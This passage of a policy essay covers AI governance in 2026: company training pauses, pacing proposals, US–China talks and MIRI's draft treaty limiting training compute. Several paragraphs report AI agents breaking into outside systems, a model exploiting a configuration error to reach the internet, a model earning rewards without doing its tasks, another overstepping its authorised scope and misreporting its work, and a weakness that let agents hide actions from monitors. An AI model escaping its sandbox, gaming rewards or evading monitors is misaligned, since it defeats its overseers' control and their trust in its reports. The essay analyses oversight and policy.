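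On prohibitions, the record so far fits the second view better, because both states dropped their strongest rule and neither has restored it. But a ban would need inspectors, reporting channels and agreed definitions, and the disclosure laws are beginning to supply them. How much these laws help depends largely on which incidents companies have to report. California will learn little about how often models escape control if companies report only escapes that injure someone or involve deception. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if no one was hurt, and the states could adopt the same definition without banning anything.

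## Company pauses and voluntary pledges in 2026

The state laws on frontier models hold a company to the safety framework it publishes, but the company decides what to promise. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, which is more than any of those laws requires. It dropped the promise in February 2026, yet by August both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused parts of their training.

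### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set safeguards for different levels of model ability. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company had to protect the model better against misuse and theft. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

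The pledge was more specific than most of the declarations. It bound a named company, depended on test results and allowed training to resume once the safeguards were in place. But it carried no penalty, and Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
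- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had put competitiveness first.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

The difficulty with tests is real and would also affect a legal threshold. But doubt about whether a model is dangerous is as much a reason to pause as to continue. The argument about safeguards is an even weaker defence, because a pledge to pause matters most when a company cannot make its next model safe. Anthropic removed the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected that problem.

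The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals and requires a report on risks every three to six months. California's SB 53 would probably not have made the old pledge enforceable, because Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

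### What stopped, and on what terms it restarted

The summer's pauses came after the companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests. The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

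| Company | What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor or a manual review |
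| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From September to 1 October | Security flaws fixed and internet access blocked |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at least | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |

The companies made these decisions themselves. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, it "voluntarily informed" the government, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

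Neither company stopped all its work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was using the smaller runs to check its safeguards before starting the largest one. That run resumed on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

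The new safeguards have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they check. A company under financial pressure would save a lot of money by monitoring less, and could legally do so.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some reinforcement learning (RL), then resumed them with a monitor that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Earlier, in February, it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

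OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gives 20 September, so the pause may have lasted less than two weeks. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

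OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had reported that a pilot review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

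These cases show that a developer can interrupt even its most important training runs and continue them weeks later. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long pause or let someone else decide when to resume. The Statement on Superintelligence would leave that decision to scientists and the public, whereas in 2026 each company set its own conditions and decided when it had met them.

### The shelved model and the winter delay

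OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*). The decision is close to what the Pro-Human Declaration calls for, since OpenAI withheld a powerful system partly because it did not stay within its limits.

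But OpenAI kept developing the line and has since released GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Neither group is as independent of OpenAI as a regulator would be.

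Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company said no incident had prompted the delay, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues during that time. Smaller research projects have continued, and the company is moving more than 100 people to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens already moved (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

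Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. It still accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post, but it doesn't show whether the company used the time well. The article also notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

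### The industry's calls for pacing

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it.

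By September some leaders wanted to slow down sooner. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so that they can check its training and safety practices.
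2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including ways to check compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei said he saw little use in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

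According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Companies can carry out little of the plan alone because the second and third steps depend on governments. Even the first step has proved difficult. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says they have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

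### Slowing down and prohibiting

Amodei does not want a ban. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that stopping could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and the Statement's signatories disagree mainly about enforcement; otherwise, they disagree about the goal.

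Anthropic's new waiting period shows how little a slowdown can amount to. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose that self-improving AI goes through six more generations, the number that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument. The waits would add at most

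6 × 14 = 84 days

under Anthropic's rule, and between

6 × 60 = 360 and 6 × 90 = 540 days

under the proposed law. The law might therefore gain roughly the year that Amodei considers valuable, but Anthropic's own rule would gain less than three months. The real delays would be shorter, since people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

Häggström compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. The comparison holds only if the driver cannot learn where the edge is. Amodei thinks researchers can learn where the danger lies from current models if they have time, but if he is wrong, a slowdown only postpones the disaster.

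Amodei's proposed legislation would go beyond pacing by letting officials block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also extend the waiting period. This resembles the Declaration's independent oversight, except that it would allow development until an official objected, instead of prohibiting superintelligence from the start. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling these officials. He also expects large companies to write the rules to keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

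### Washington's voluntary approach

Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary sharing of frontier models with the government in June 2026, also rules out mandatory licensing. An official who found a model dangerous therefore could not use the order to deny the company a license.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Sam Altman says the companies also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would not face a fine, though it would risk its reputation and the president's goodwill.

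The government has been stricter when it could use other laws. Before the July letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its abilities were similar to those of the suspended models. Federal officials can therefore halt a product quickly, but export controls mainly govern who gets access to a technology, so they are a poor substitute for rules on what a company may train.

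Altman hopes the accord will lead to common limits on AI progress. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a possible measure, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. By OpenAI's figures, it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training had made the newer model far more capable, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress made in almost three years.

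### Competition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer a general slowdown to a race but still refuse to slow down alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models, the last on 18 November.

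Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI may find another pause harder to afford. Its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The pauses of 2026 show that a delay of several weeks is possible despite competition, but not what a company would do if safety required a year-long delay.

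In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that society should not leave the decision to companies with so much to gain, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution. A law could start with the restart conditions the companies have already used. An inspector could check whether a training cluster has live internet access or whether a monitor covers every run that uses tools. A condition like "satisfied with our progress" would have to become a published test, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether the company had met it.

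## A draft treaty against superintelligence and how it would be checked

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, and so does a country. A treaty could stop the main competitors at the same time, but each government would want proof that the others had stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most detailed plan for this. It contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

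The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it is meant for every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

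Each government would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its jurisdiction build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, as does Sanders and Casar's bill. Because that definition is hard to apply, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations.

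### Limits on training

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | More than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Any other training | More than 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any other training | Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

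An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Groups of chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second or work together on one task.

The upper limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the figure at which Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Under the treaty, their owners could keep running them but could not improve them much.

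For a training run that needs approval, the government concerned would give the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the number of computing operations. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the upper limit.

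### Registering the chips

Limits on training do little unless inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster above the limit and either move it to a declared facility or declare its existing site. The government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

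Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier than it sounds because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors in them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes a machine essential to making those processors.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would prevent training but still let finished models run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

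Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Someone who owned exactly 16 would not have to register them. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit ones. If the owner uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half the maximum speed, the cluster performs

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

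It would reach the level that requires approval in

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days,

and the upper limit in a hundred times as long, or two years. Scher and colleagues conclude that someone could secretly cross the lower line but would find it impractical to cross the upper one.

This is less reassuring for older models, because the limit on their further training is only 10^23 operations, which the same cluster would reach in 73 days. Its owner could download an open-weight model trained with far more than 10^24 operations and illegally improve it in less than three months, without owning enough chips to have to register.

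### Chips already sold

The authors want to begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could train a forbidden model the fastest. The times below are based on the same assumptions about speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
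| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips from its size, heat and power lines. To find smaller ones, governments would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect and offer asylum. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

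The timetable also conflicts with the treaty. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips, but the timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A cluster of 99 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about four months.

Smuggling is a bigger problem. The authors estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure were hidden in one place, those 1,000 chips could reach the upper limit in 12 days. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, no more than many factories use, so a satellite would be unlikely to detect them. But they would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's law. The plan is much better at preventing a very large secret project than at enforcing its own limit.

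### Training spread over many sites

A developer could avoid owning a conspicuous cluster by linking many small ones over the internet. The American company Prime Intellect did this openly in late 2024, when it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using groups of eight H100s on three continents. By the usual formula, that took

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations,

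six times the level at which the treaty would require approval.

Under the draft's definition, chips that work together on one task count as one cluster wherever they are, but chips spread across many sites would be hard to find. Suppose a company rents 50 small offices and puts 16 chips in each. At full efficiency, the chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, or about 44 days if slow connections cut their speed to a third. They would cost around $25 million.

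In response, the authors propose banning research into spreading training over many sites and having governments make reasonable efforts to track chip sales. The ban would slow further improvements, but it cannot withdraw methods already published. Sales records and whistleblowers look more promising, because a project would have to obtain 800 chips and dozens of people might help run 50 offices. Neither would help much against a government that ran the project itself and could threaten its staff.

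### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. They take this figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four. It may be higher now, since METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but METR measured the models' capabilities rather than the company's savings in computing.

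If a factor of three continued for three years, a legal run of just under 10^24 operations would produce a model that today requires

3^3 × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

With the lowest and highest estimates, the multiplier would be about 6 or about 150 instead of 27. To keep the same control over what people could secretly train, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to

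16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6,

which is less than one chip. Inspectors would soon have to check ordinary people's computers.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing. Governments would have to prevent research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

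Many scientists would object to a law against ideas, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech.

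Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it here because models improve through both more computing and better algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the other open. They also argue that inspecting home computers would be worse. Their case is persuasive if the halt must last for decades. For a halt of a year or two, the technical body could lower the limits instead. The draft lets it do so immediately, for 30 days, if delay would be a security risk.

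It is less clear that officials could tell which research to ban. The draft encourages work on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. But "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. An official who read the paper before publication would probably have approved it as an application, yet the treaty's drafters credit the transformer with about two years' worth of progress.

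The draft's upper limit on training compute is also out of date. The limit, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, left a margin of roughly one year at the assumed rate of progress. That year has now passed, so negotiators would have to start from a lower figure.

### Gains after training

Under the draft, giving a model better instructions or tools, or letting it compute for longer before it answers, does not count as training. The treaty's technical body would test models for gains in capability from these methods and could tighten the training limits in response, but tighter limits would not restrict models that already exist.

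The authors considered this acceptable because the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require "more invasive measures".

That point may be close, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude already leads. A treaty that started now would leave such models running in thousands of data centres. Inspectors would probably need to know what customers were asking the models to do, and hospitals and armies would strongly resist disclosing this.

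### Inspections and two earlier treaties

If a government suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that the other country had not declared. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 visits a year. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would share everything it knew with both countries.

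The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was easy to check partly because neither side could keep any missiles of the banned type, so an inspector who saw one had found a violation. Missiles are also large. Inspectors at the gates of certain former missile factories could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry one, without entering the factory. A data centre is much harder to judge from the gate because the same chips can switch between legal work and illegal training, so the draft treaty puts inspectors and instruments inside.

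The missile inspections ended after 13 years, although the treaty had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as the ban lasted.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer model, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Its members have declared 97 weapons factories, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

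MIRI's draft copies the idea but requires a vote to approve an inspection rather than to block one. Approval would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw in a treaty between governments that do not trust each other. Intelligence agencies could still watch a suspicious building from outside, but inspections are meant for cases where that is not enough. The drafters could fix the flaw by adopting the chemical treaty's rule or by denying the inspected country a vote.

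### Countries outside the agreement

Members could not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty without special permission, so access to chips would be a reason to join. If members had credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, they would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same would apply to a member that cheated or a country that had left.

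A government that attacked would have to explain its reasons publicly and say what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent. They argue that an open threat deters better than a vague one and lets the treaty set limits on the use of force.

But a country outside the treaty has made no promise about retaliation, and it might have nuclear weapons. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that a training run is an armed attack. Governments can also be wrong about the evidence, as the United States and Britain were when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that it turned out not to have. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review an attack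 only after it had begun.

### How the halt would end

The treaty would have no end date, and the authors expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had a record of several years of solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Lifting it would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

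Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the draft treaty specifies who would decide whether to lift the ban. Only the Executive Council could change the treaty, and only by consensus, so the United States and China would initially both have to agree. Other members could make recommendations, and a review conference would meet every three years, but the public would have no direct say. A government that expected to win a race to superintelligence could insist that the conditions for lifting the ban had been met, but the other could block this by refusing to agree.

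A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Either leading power seems unlikely to do so voluntarily. The authors mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. That would make leaving pointless, but it would also let each side cripple much of the other's economy in an unrelated crisis.

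### The talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. The first two include a joint declaration by the two presidents, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training do not begin until the third stage. The talks that began in 2026 have covered parts of the first two stages.

In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), so the dialogue covers AI in general despite its name.

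The US and Chinese governments also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which to share. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country might be one such incident. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

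US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods would help both countries write rules but would not oblige either to stop anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest result was an agreement, described by Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes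 further than the Biden–Xi agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it applies only to military use and does not limit the power of the AI systems that companies may build.

China's stated position is closer to the declarations than Trump's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies published in September 2025, also lists preventing loss of control among its principles. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and a government can favour human control while its companies build increasingly capable systems. Trump promised at the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, and he has little reason to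 accept a limit while he believes the United States is winning the race.

Chip policy is also moving away from what the draft needs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, access to foreign chips will give it little reason to join a treaty, and inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain.

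The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither is known to have proposed a limit on training, so the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline for a finished agreement is no longer realistic.
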